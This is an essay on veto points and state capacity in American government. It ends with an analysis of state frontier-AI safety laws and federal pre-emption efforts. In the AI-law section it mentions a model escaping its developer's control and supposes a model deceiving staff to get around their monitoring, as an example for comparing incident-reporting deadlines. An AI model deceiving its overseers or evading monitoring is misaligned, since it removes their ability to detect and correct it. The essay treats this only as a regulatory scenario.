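Most disputes in Congress look more like the later stage of post-communist reform, with the parties wanting to move policy in different directions. But the parties sometimes agree on the direction. In 2023, under divided government, the vetoes did not stop Congress from trimming one of the procedures that Fukuyama complains about. It passed a debt agreement that also capped most environmental impact statements at 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects.

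### Vaccines, weapons and a collapsed road

Cowen's main argument against Fukuyama is that the United States still performs well when it matters. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that helped companies develop, test and manufacture Covid vaccines in 2020. Cowen thinks it saved at least two million lives worldwide. He also argues that the Pentagon got around its slow purchasing system by working with newer companies, such as the software firm Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril.

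Fukuyama replied that these successes had all come from bypassing the normal rules. "You cannot run a government by exception," he told Cowen. His example was the section of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia that collapsed after a tanker fire in June 2023, which Governor Josh Shapiro reopened within two weeks.

Fukuyama added that some of what Shapiro did was illegal. That is doubtful as a general description, because Shapiro had declared a disaster, which allows a Pennsylvania governor to suspend many procedural rules. The crews opened temporary lanes, and the permanent bridge took many more months. They had the governor's full attention and worked around the clock, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from suspending rules.

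Operation Warp Speed has the same complication, because it combined fewer rules with billions of dollars, and both probably helped. Congress allows some agencies to sign agreements that are exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and the government used such agreements for many of its vaccine contracts. It also promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, which removed much of the companies' financial risk.

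Cowen was right that a state's capacity includes the power to make lawful exceptions, such as suspending rules in a pandemic. But such exceptions do little for routine work, because a governor can personally oversee one road but not every permit application in the state. When the Pentagon buys software in the normal way, according to Fukuyama, officials spend a couple of years gathering requirements, a year inviting bids and another two judging them, and the contractor delivers five years later. Cowen agreed with Fukuyama's proposed reforms to this process and disputed only how much of American government it represents.

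The two men's views moved closer, and Fukuyama suggested that they had been talking past each other. Counting emergency successes or bad software projects cannot settle their remaining disagreement, because both men chose their examples for the outcome. A fairer test would draw ordinary projects at random and compare those that followed the normal rules with similar ones that were exempt.

### Governing around Congress in 2025

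Trump's second term comes closest to an experiment in removing checks. King (2025), in *Governing by Decree*, counts 137 executive orders by 24 April 2025, including 26 on the day Trump took office, compared with 37 in Joe Biden's first 100 days. Trump signed 225 by the end of the year, more than in his entire first term.

One of the orders President Trump signed on the first day of his second term created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a White House team that Elon Musk led in practice until May 2025. Its staff gained access to agencies' data and pressed agencies to cancel contracts and dismiss employees. In July the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's order blocking mass layoffs. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said in November that about 317,000 federal employees had left during the year and 68,000 had joined. Most of those who left had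 resigned or retired, many under an offer of several months' paid leave.

DOGE saved much less than Musk had promised. During the 2024 campaign he spoke of cutting $2 trillion, but by October 2025 DOGE claimed $214 billion in savings, many of which outsiders could not verify. Federal spending still rose by about 4 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, to roughly $7 trillion. Most of that money goes to benefits, defence and interest, which a president cannot cut much without Congress. By November, Kupor said, DOGE no longer existed as a central organization.

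No single measure shows how well the federal government performed before and after these changes, and the evidence for particular tasks is uneven. Illegal crossings of the southern border fell in 2025 to their lowest level in decades, so the administration could act on a priority. But Congress also gave the immigration agencies a lot of money that year, in a law that needed no Democratic votes. Sitaraman expects the changes to produce a state with strong security agencies and depleted welfare and regulatory ones.

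Other agencies became less able to do the work Congress assigned them. The administration cancelled 83 per cent of the US Agency for International Development's programmes before closing it. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff within months. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed hundreds of employees who oversee the nuclear weapons stockpile, then reversed most of the dismissals within days.

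Some of this was intentional, and a government that provides less foreign aid because it wants to has not failed in the ordinary sense. But Congress had funded these tasks and had not repealed the laws assigning them, so bypassing the checks reduced state capacity in those fields.

The experiment still provides little evidence about Fukuyama's proposal to cut procedures and trust officials more, because the administration mostly dismissed officials while keeping many of the rules and adding new political approvals. The results would have been much more informative if it had repealed the purchasing rules and kept experienced purchasing officers.

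Orders also can't fully replace laws. Sitaraman points out that some policies need a statute, that courts can strike orders down, and that the next president can reverse them. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. A rule that may last only four years is of little use to a company planning a power station that will run for 40. Henisz described this problem, and Sitaraman also sees it in the cancellation of government contracts. Companies and universities that expect the government to break its promises will ask for more money or decline to work with it.

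Congress made much of this possible. Brookings' *Is the growth of executive power a threat to constitutional democracy?* (2025) notes that legislators have given presidents more than 120 emergency powers. It also argues that checks work only if members of Congress want to defend it as an institution, and that polarization has made them less willing to challenge a president of their party. Polarization can therefore cause too much obstruction of legislation and too little resistance to the president. The Republican majority, for example, could not get a voting bill past a Democratic filibuster, and it did little to stop its own president from overriding spending laws.

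### Causes other than vetoes

The dismissals of 2025 illustrate what Sitaraman calls the asymmetry of building and breaking, one of the fifteen causes of state decline he lists. A president can dismiss an expert in a day, but the next president cannot replace twenty years' experience of a programme that quickly. Capacity can therefore fall over time even if the two parties alternate in power and one always tries to rebuild. This decline requires no veto, and it can happen faster where there are fewer vetoes because fewer people can block the cuts.

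Another cause he identifies is that the government's staff has not grown with its workload. The American population has more than doubled since the 1950s, and new industries have appeared, but the number of civilian federal employees has barely changed. Contractors do much of the additional work, and Sitaraman argues that they have sometimes raised costs and drained expertise from government. An agency with too few people will be slow to approve a project even if its procedures are simple, so someone waiting for a permit can easily mistake understaffing for excessive procedure.

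Presidents of both parties have campaigned against the bureaucracy. Reagan joked about government help, and Bill Clinton announced that the era of big government was over. Sitaraman thinks these attacks damaged the public trust that lets agencies work with some independence from politics. He also blames decades of privatization and deregulation, the decline of unions and other groups that once demanded a stronger state, hostile court decisions, and political spending by very rich people.

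Three of Sitaraman's fifteen causes are close to Fukuyama's own: distrust of state power, legislative gridlock and excessive procedure. The others either compete with Fukuyama's explanation or complement it. Sitaraman does not estimate how much each cause contributed, but he says the length of the list should shift the burden of proof to those who think the decline is temporary. Length alone is not enough to shift it, because several of the causes may be small or effects of one another.

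His definition also settles part of the argument in advance, because it counts the power to regulate private companies as one of four elements of state strength. Any successful deregulation therefore makes the state weaker by definition. In 1978, for example, Congress decided that the government should stop setting air fares and routes, and the government carried out that decision. Fukuyama's definition, by contrast, would not count this as a loss of capacity.

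Researchers could separate the effects of understaffing from those of procedure by comparing offices that follow the same rules but have very different numbers of staff. If the better-staffed offices are much faster, hiring would do more good than removing vetoes. The large and uneven staff losses of 2025 may make such comparisons possible, if researchers can account for why some offices lost more people than others.

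### Does gridlock create demand for a strongman?

Fukuyama claims that excessive procedure makes voters want a leader who ignores the rules. He told Ian Bremmer of GZERO Media that people are "just fed up" with legal constraints. If he is right, vetocracy endangers democracy as well as good administration. The damage of 2025 would then be partly a delayed result of the vetoes, and defenders of each veto ought to take it into account.

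For this to be true, voters must notice that government is failing, blame the constraints and then choose a candidate who promises to ignore them. There is little evidence that this happens. Voters usually care more about the economy than about institutions. In November 2024, Gallup found that 21 per cent of Americans named government or poor leadership as the country's most important problem, an unusually high figure, but Sitaraman warns that many of them may have meant President Biden. Trump won the popular vote that month by about 1.5 percentage points, after several years of high inflation, so his victory need not reflect a widespread wish for fewer checks.

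Other countries do not show a simple relationship either. Hungary had a single-chamber parliament and relatively few vetoes when Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010 and began to weaken its courts. Switzerland has many vetoes and has had no strongman.

Gridlock might affect presidents more than voters. A president who cannot get a bill through Congress has a reason to stretch old emergency powers, whatever the public thinks of it. King cites political scientist Juan Linz's argument that presidential systems handle intense polarization less well than parliamentary ones and so tend towards forceful executive action. But King also notes that Trump governed by executive order while his party controlled both chambers, and considers this a deliberate strategy. Republicans were seven votes short of ending a filibuster, so obstruction may have contributed, but they had not tried and failed to pass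 most of what he ordered.

Immigration is the example that best fits Fukuyama's argument. Congress had failed to agree on reform for decades, many voters were angry about the border, and Trump promised to act without waiting for legislators. Tariffs fit poorly, because no frustrated majority had been demanding them. Testing the argument properly would require surveying the same people over time to see whether those who live with stalled projects and long waits become more willing to support a leader who ignores the courts.

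## The case for veto points: error, haste and tyranny

Vetoes may be worth keeping even if they weaken a government. Their defenders say vetoes catch mistakes, slow down hasty majorities and make tyranny harder. Each argument supports a different kind of veto and has its own weakness.

### Catching mistakes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organization should make decisions when everyone in it is fallible. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a "hierarchy", in which two reviewers must both approve a project, with a "polyarchy", in which approval from either is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to any number of reviewers.

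A bill that must clear a committee, two chambers and a president faces a hierarchy of screens, each of which can stop it. Suppose each screen passes a good proposal with probability *p* and a bad one with a lower probability *q*. If the screens err independently, a good proposal clears all *n* of them with probability *pⁿ* and a bad one with probability *qⁿ*. Extra screens therefore stop more proposals of both kinds, but they reduce a bad proposal's chance of passing by a larger proportion.

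For example, suppose half of all proposals are good, and each screen passes 95 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones. A good proposal adds 10 if it passes, and a bad one subtracts 30. With n screens, the average value of a proposal is 5 × 0.95ⁿ − 15 × 0.3ⁿ.

| Screens | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | −10 |
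| 1 | 95% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 3.16 |
| 3 | 86% | 2.7% | 3.88 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.8% | 3.95 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.2% | 3.83 |
| 17 | 42% | almost none | 2.09 |

The fourth screen prevents losses worth 0.28 per proposal and blocks gains worth 0.21. The fifth prevents losses worth only 0.09 and blocks gains worth 0.20, because hardly any bad proposals are left to catch. The last row sets the number of screens to the number of federal agencies that, according to Fukuyama, may have to approve a big project. Together, that many screens stop more than half of good proposals, even though each wrongly refuses only one in 20.

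Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for the best number of screens. When reviews cost nothing, it is

*n* = ln(*β* ln *q* / ln *p*) / ln(*p*/*q*),

where *β* is the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones. Here *β* is 3 and the formula gives 3.7, so four is the best whole number. Better proposals need less screening. If nine in ten were good, two screens would be best. Costly reviews also favour fewer screens, and at 0.5 per review the best number in the original example falls to three.

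In the model, reviewers can also add more value when none of them has a veto. If five reviewers each have the same accuracy as before and any four can approve a proposal, the average value of a proposal rises to 4.43, higher than any chain of vetoes can achieve. One mistaken reviewer can no longer block a good proposal, and a bad proposal still passes only if at least four reviewers wrongly approve it. The disadvantage is that all five must review every proposal, whereas in a chain the later reviewers see only what the earlier ones approved.

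These results depend on the reviewers making independent errors. Suppose instead that a fifth of bad proposals rest on a mistake that every reviewer shares. If each screen still passes 30 per cent of bad proposals overall, two screens are best and are worth only about 1.3. Further screens miss the shared mistake too, and they reject more good proposals. Two chambers that rely on the same flawed forecast, or follow the same party leader, may therefore provide little more protection than one.

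A more damaging objection is that people block proposals for reasons other than quality. The senators who delayed Michael McFaul's appointment as ambassador, for example, were not mistaken about his qualifications. Sah and Stiglitz assume that all reviewers want the same thing and disagree only because their information differs. Tsebelis assumes almost the reverse, that the players know what each policy does and disagree about what they want. Real veto holders differ in both their information and their goals.

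Suppose each holder also blocks a fifth of all proposals, good or bad, to protect an interest or extract a favour. Four screens then stop two thirds of the good proposals and are worth 1.62, compared with 2.02 for two screens. The result is worse if the holders object mainly to good proposals, as a company might object to a rule that ends its monopoly.

The model also assigns every rejection a value of zero, which assumes that keeping existing law does no harm. All the figures are invented, so they cannot be used to determine how many vetoes a country should have. But they show that the error argument supports a few independent, disinterested checks, and that it gets weaker with each one added.

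### Slowing down hasty majorities

The American founders worried about rapid changes in the law as well as bad laws. *The Federalist 62* (1788), a newspaper essay that scholars generally attribute to James Madison, urged New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. It argued that large single assemblies give in to sudden passions and need a smaller, steadier body to correct them. Each state election was replacing half the representatives, and the laws changed with them.

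Madison thought this instability discouraged investment, because no prudent merchant would enter a new trade that might become illegal before the venture was complete. He also thought it favoured the "moneyed few", who could follow every change in the rules and profit from it, over ordinary people who could not. Modern critics usually argue that vetoes favour the rich, but on Madison's account, laws that change too easily also favour them.

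Madison objected to laws too long to read and too incoherent to understand, and he expected a Senate to reduce their number. Teles has a similar complaint, but he blames vetoes for making laws longer and less coherent. Both could be right if vetoes lead Congress to change the law less often but make each change more complicated.

In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto mainly as a way for presidents to protect their office from Congress, but also as a guard against laws passed in haste. He thought a law was safer if people in different positions examined it, because they were less likely to share the same error or passion. The screening model requires reviewers to be independent in this way.

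Hamilton admitted that a power to stop bad laws can also stop good ones. He considered the loss acceptable because he thought the states' greatest fault was making and changing too many laws. He was judging the state legislatures of the 1780s, and his argument is less persuasive when applied to a Congress that often fails to pass its annual budget on time.

He also expected the veto to prevent some bad laws even when nobody used it, since legislators who fear a veto may not try to pass them. The same fear can discourage good laws, and neither effect appears in a count of vetoed bills.

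In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast found evidence for the value of stable rules in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings often forced people to lend to them and then changed the terms. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan. The crown later cut the rate to 8 per cent, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

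After the revolution of 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament began to assign particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 lenders to the government formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the crown without Parliament's approval. They took up a third of the Bank's first loan on the opening day. North and Weingast report that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, while prices rose by less than a quarter.

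William III could borrow far more because he could not break his promises on his own, and he used the money to fight France. This is the best example of a veto strengthening a state, and it supports Henisz's explanation of why constraints attract investment. War increased the government's need to borrow, but need alone had not persuaded lenders to fund the earlier Stuarts. The effect of the veto is harder to separate from that of the new taxes, because lenders also trust a borrower with more income.

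Lenders trusted Parliament partly because, in North and Weingast's words, it "represented wealth holders". The veto gave much more security to people who owned property and had a voice in Parliament than to people who paid the taxes but could not vote. Parliament's consent made promises credible to the groups it represented, but not necessarily fair to everyone else.

Hamilton himself made the best objection to slowing government down. In *The Federalist 22* (1787), he attacked the Congress that existed before the Constitution, in which important decisions needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states. If a few delegations were absent, all business could stop, and Delaware and Rhode Island, with about a sixtieth of the population, had stopped it several times. He compared this to the Polish parliament, where a single member could block a decision.

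Hamilton argued that such rules do most damage in an emergency, when a country has to do something. The majority must then accept the minority's terms or fail to act. He also thought that they make corruption cheaper. Suppose a foreign power wants to stop a 100-member assembly from making peace. If peace needs a simple majority, it must win over 50 members. If it needs two thirds, 34 are enough. (The Constitution he was defending nevertheless requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty.)

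Hamilton's two essays are not quite consistent, because a president supported by 34 senators can also defeat a majority. He relied on the requirement that presidents state their objections and on Congress's power to override a veto. He thought two thirds of both chambers were unlikely to support a bad law at the same time, but polarization now makes that much agreement unlikely for good laws too.

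### Preventing tyranny

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison wrote that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. He considered elections the main safeguard but wanted others in case they failed. He proposed giving the members of each branch the power and a personal motive to resist the others, because "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Dividing power between the states and the national government added a second layer of protection.

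This argument requires rival officials to hold vetoes, but it does not require them to be wise or disinterested. A self-interested senator who resists a president's attempt to take over Congress's powers is doing what Madison wanted. Self-interest damages the screening model but helps here, at least when the senator's interest lies with the Senate. The argument fails when senators care more about their party than about their institution, the weakness Brookings identified in today's Congress.

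To protect minorities from the majority, Madison relied less on vetoes than on the variety of factions in a large republic, as he had in *Federalist* No. 10. He distrusted the alternative, an authority independent of society, because it might side with the oppressors. He also warned that a president with an absolute veto might fail to use it in ordinary times and abuse it in extraordinary ones.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how much protection a rational person would want when choosing a group's voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two costs. *External costs* are the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against their interests. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity because the person can then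 veto everything. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise as more people must consent.

The best rule minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Suppose ten households share a private road and *k* of them must agree to any decision. Let the external costs be (10 − *k*)² and the decision costs *k*³/20. The total is about 81 if one household must agree, 26.8 if six must, 26.2 if seven must, and 50 if all ten must, so seven is the best number. If the group can also take a household's land, the external costs might be five times as high, and the best number would then rise to nine.

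A simple majority has no special status in this theory, and different decisions call for different rules. Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want something close to unanimity before a government could take away established rights, and a less demanding rule for most public services. As an example of the stricter rule, they mention local zoning boards, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before changing how a piece of land may be used.

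Considering either cost alone leads to an extreme rule. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, says that a rational person would always support unanimity if agreement cost nothing. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the cost of deciding mattered.

The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise especially fast as the rule nears unanimity. If only six of ten households must agree, they can leave an unreasonable one out of the deal, but if all ten must agree, any household can demand most of the benefit in return for its consent. This is the toll that Teles describes in Congress, and people who hold out stubbornly can collect the most from it.

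The main difficulty with the theory is its starting point. People who choose a voting rule without knowing their future position would weigh the harm of action and inaction fairly, but real people inherit a constitution and a distribution of property and power. A factory owner whose smoke blows over the town would accept unanimity for new rules, since the owner can then veto any limit on smoke. Buchanan and Tullock count the benefits lost when bargains fail among the decision costs, but the factory's neighbours bear those costs, not the owner.

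Poland has a similar problem with a veto meant to restrain the government. Donald Tusk's coalition has been trying to undo the previous Law and Justice government's changes to the courts, but presidents aligned with that party have repeatedly blocked it. *Executive Veto* (Kuo 2026) describes most such vetoes as a power to delay a bill and make the legislature reconsider it. But they can kill a bill if the override threshold is too high. In Poland the threshold is three fifths of the lower house, which Tusk's coalition does not have. A veto protects whatever was in place when its holder began to use it, including damage an earlier government did.

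### Miller and Huq on who benefits

The political scientist Lisa Miller makes a broader version of this objection in a Boston Review (2025) essay, arguing that checks and balances mainly serve people who benefit from inaction. When defenders say that vetoes protect minorities, she asks which ones, because the richest 1 per cent are also a minority and have much better access to politicians than most people.

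Miller's main example is health care. Every rich democracy has medical associations and insurers, but she argues that they had so many places to stop a national insurance scheme only in the United States. For much of the twentieth century, they needed only a few sympathetic committee members to do it. Southern Democrats, who wanted to keep federal officials away from segregated hospitals, chaired the two most important committees and often helped.

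She also cites a 1966 bill against racial discrimination in the sale and rental of housing. It passed the House, but the Senate's 54 to 42 vote to end a filibuster fell short of the two thirds then required. This veto harmed a vulnerable minority and protected people who wanted to discriminate against it. Congress passed a fair housing law two years later, so the filibuster only delayed the change.

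Some of Miller's evidence is weaker. She notes that fewer than 5 per cent of the bills introduced since the Second World War have become law, but members introduce many bills they never expect to pass. She also attributes the defeat of popular policies to vetoes, although support in a poll can shrink once people learn what a policy will cost them.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq replied in Boston Review that Miller's remedy would have removed some of the few restraints on President Trump. Courts had slowed unlawful detentions of immigrants and citizens and stopped the White House from unlawfully withholding money from states and universities. Congress can also investigate a president without passing a law. Huq added that elected leaders who dismantle democracy usually begin by disabling the courts and legislatures that could stop them.

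He doubts that majorities would reliably support the policies Miller prefers, since Trump had just won more votes than his opponent. He also points out that Congress passed the New Deal and the Great Society programmes under the same basic checks. Miller partly anticipates this point, attributing those programmes to periods when one party firmly controlled Congress and the presidency and had the support of large social movements.

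Miller and Huq are mostly discussing different vetoes. Miller's examples are laws that Congress failed to pass, while Huq's are actions that officials took against particular people and institutions, often without legal authority. Someone can consistently want fewer obstacles to passing laws and strong obstacles to actions like these. Courts are also far from a complete safeguard, since the Supreme Court let the mass staff cuts of 2025 proceed. But Huq is right that Miller offers no way to tell essential checks from the rest.

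### Telling essential checks from the rest

The error argument implies that a veto should belong to someone with no stake in the outcome, and the tyranny argument implies that it should belong to someone who does not depend on the people they restrain. A judge usually meets both conditions, while a senator who blocks a nomination to get a building project at home fails the first. But this test cannot distinguish between two decisions by the same holder, such as a Supreme Court ruling that protects a prisoner and the one that let states refuse the expansion of Medicaid.

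Veto points can also be distinguished by what they block. A veto that stops an official from breaking an existing law protects a decision that a legislature has already made, while a veto over a new law prevents a legislature from making one. This distinction explains most of the disagreement between Miller and Huq but does not fully settle it, because the 1966 filibuster blocked only a new law and still left people exposed to discrimination.

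A third test is whether the veto expires or someone can override it. Nobody needs to know in advance which vetoes will be mistaken to apply this test. Miller suggests a Senate that can delay bills but not stop them, much as the British House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year. Delay is enough to deal with haste, since a majority that still wants the law a year later is not acting on a sudden passion. But it doesn't give enough protection against a government that would use the year to rig the next election, and it can last too long in an emergency.

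The last test compares the harm of wrongly allowing an action with the harm of wrongly blocking it. A person deported unlawfully may be impossible to bring back, while a lawful deportation can usually wait a few weeks, so wrongly blocking a deportation is the safer mistake. With a tax cut, either mistake is usually easier to correct. But inaction can also do permanent harm, as when people die for lack of medical care, so a veto is not automatically the cautious choice.

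| Veto | Who holds it | How it ends | If the blocked action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order stopping a deportation | A judge with no personal stake | A higher court can lift it, and emergency orders soon expire | Officials might be unable to bring the person back |
| President's veto of a bill | An official whom voters elect | Two thirds of both chambers can override it | Congress could repeal most laws, though not all their effects |
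| Filibuster of a bill | A minority of at least 41 senators | It lasts until 60 senators vote to end debate | The same |
| Hold on a nomination | One senator, sometimes anonymously | Senate leaders can force a vote, at the cost of time | The president could dismiss most appointees |

Comparing harms is the most useful of these tests for deciding whether a veto should exist, because it considers the harm of blocking an action as well as the harm of allowing it. Whether the veto can be overridden or expires matters more for deciding how strong it should be. By these tests, the court order is the easiest to defend and the hold on a nomination is the hardest. The filibuster is hard to defend on ordinary bills but easier to defend on laws that would change how elections work, because a party that uses such a law to rig elections also makes the law harder to repeal.

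This suggests treating different kinds of decision differently, as Buchanan and Tullock recommended. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed something similar in his 2021 essay *The Bulldozer vs. Vetocracy Political Axis*. He uses "bulldozer" to describe the opposite of vetocracy, where one actor can do something disruptive without asking permission. A system can allow vetoes at some levels and free action at others. On Ethereum, for instance, changing the network's basic rules requires wide agreement, but anyone can launch an application that runs on it.

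A government could likewise make it hard to change election rules or the independence of the courts, and easy to change a subsidy or build a power line. But somebody has to decide which level a proposal belongs to, and opponents will claim it belongs where they have a veto. The Senate's Byrd rule already sorts proposals, but by their effect on the budget rather than the harm a mistake would do.

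## State-by-state AI law as a test of the kludgeocracy critique

Congress could decide whether Washington or the states should regulate AI developers by passing a law that pre-empts, or overrides, state laws on the subject. By December 2026 it had not agreed to do so, so the states have written most of the rules aimed specifically at the companies building the most capable AI systems. At first glance, the result looks like the disorder that Teles describes.

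States have proposed many AI laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered a bill to regulate AI. (The CCIA is a trade association of technology companies.) The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 state bills on chatbots alone. But most bills fail, and the ones that pass deal with matters as different as election deepfakes and a state's own use of AI. What the main laws require of a single company is a better test of whether they amount to a kludge than the number of bills.

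### One developer, three frontier laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

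The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. When SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no major developer was publishing risk assessments of that kind.

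New York has since passed a similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and so has Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
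| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Regularly |
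| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois entries come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The information on penalties comes from a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft.

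Suppose a developer discovers at noon on a Monday that one of its models has been deceiving staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe markedly more likely. The developer must notify New York's office and both Illinois offices by noon on Thursday, and California's by the Tuesday of the week after next. A single report sent to all four offices by noon on Thursday would meet every deadline. California and New York ask for the same four pieces of information.

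The main duties in these three laws duplicate one another but don't conflict, because none requires what another state prohibits. Lawyers will still have to watch for small differences. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each risk, while New York requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" it, so a vague document might satisfy California but not New York. Only New York requires large developers to file a statement every two years identifying their main owners and to pay a share of what it costs the state to run the law.

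States could reduce the duplication fairly easily. California and New York both let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, but neither extends this to other states' rules. If each state accepted reports written to meet another state's stricter rule, most of the repeated work on incidents would disappear without action by Congress.

Conflict could still develop, and definitions that match today may differ by 2030. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, and New York's office has the power to add reporting requirements.

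### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with a different problem, "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments.

None of this took effect. The start date moved from February to June 2026, and the law drew a legal challenge and much criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, due to start in January 2027. The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC),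 a civil liberties group, complained that the state had removed important safety and testing requirements.

A large developer might have duties under both the Colorado law and the frontier laws. That would be extra work but not duplication, because an unfair rejection of a job applicant and an escaped model are separate dangers. Chatbot laws are more likely to conflict. For example, one state could require companies to check users' ages while another restricted the collection of identity documents. Jones reports that state rules already differ in their definitions, obligations and enforcement, and I expect the strongest evidence of a harmful patchwork to come from chatbot laws rather than the frontier laws.

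### Washington's attempts to override the states

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the tax and spending bill. To get it past the Byrd rule, Republican senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. This was itself a kludge, since a state's broadband has little to do with how it regulates AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

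President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that his executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace "50 discordant State ones". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also reports that the White House published recommendations for a federal law in March 2026, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

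None of these documents is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency, acting alone, can nullify a state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that, six months after the president's warning, states were regulating AI more than before.

The order may still have had some influence. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's original act, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the federal campaign among several developments that reflected growing worry about overregulation and led Colorado to set up a bipartisan committee on the law. It is hard to judge how much the lawsuits contributed, because Colorado had already postponed the act before the president signed his order.

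In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. The 269-page draft required audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

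The same two members sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which Broadband Breakfast calls the leading bill. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

In October, Politico published a confidential rival bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have overridden some state laws and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected. A company has an interest in how it is regulated, so the draft is better evidence of what one developer would accept than of what would work.

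In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force.

### Why Congress has left the field to the states

The moratorium needed only a simple majority in July 2025 and did not get one. No filibuster was involved, so vetoes do not explain its defeat. The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition, because some supporters joined the winning side once they knew they had lost.

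Veto points matter more for an ordinary pre-emption law, which senators can filibuster and the president can veto. Trump wants a light national standard, while leading Democrats, whose party takes over Congress in January 2027, want to keep the stronger state laws. Each side can block the other's bill, and states can keep legislating meanwhile.

When Congress fails to agree on AI law, the status quo can still change, whereas in Tsebelis's theory a failure to agree preserves it. Each new state law alters the position from which the two sides bargain, and each one that industry dislikes gives it another reason to accept a federal law.

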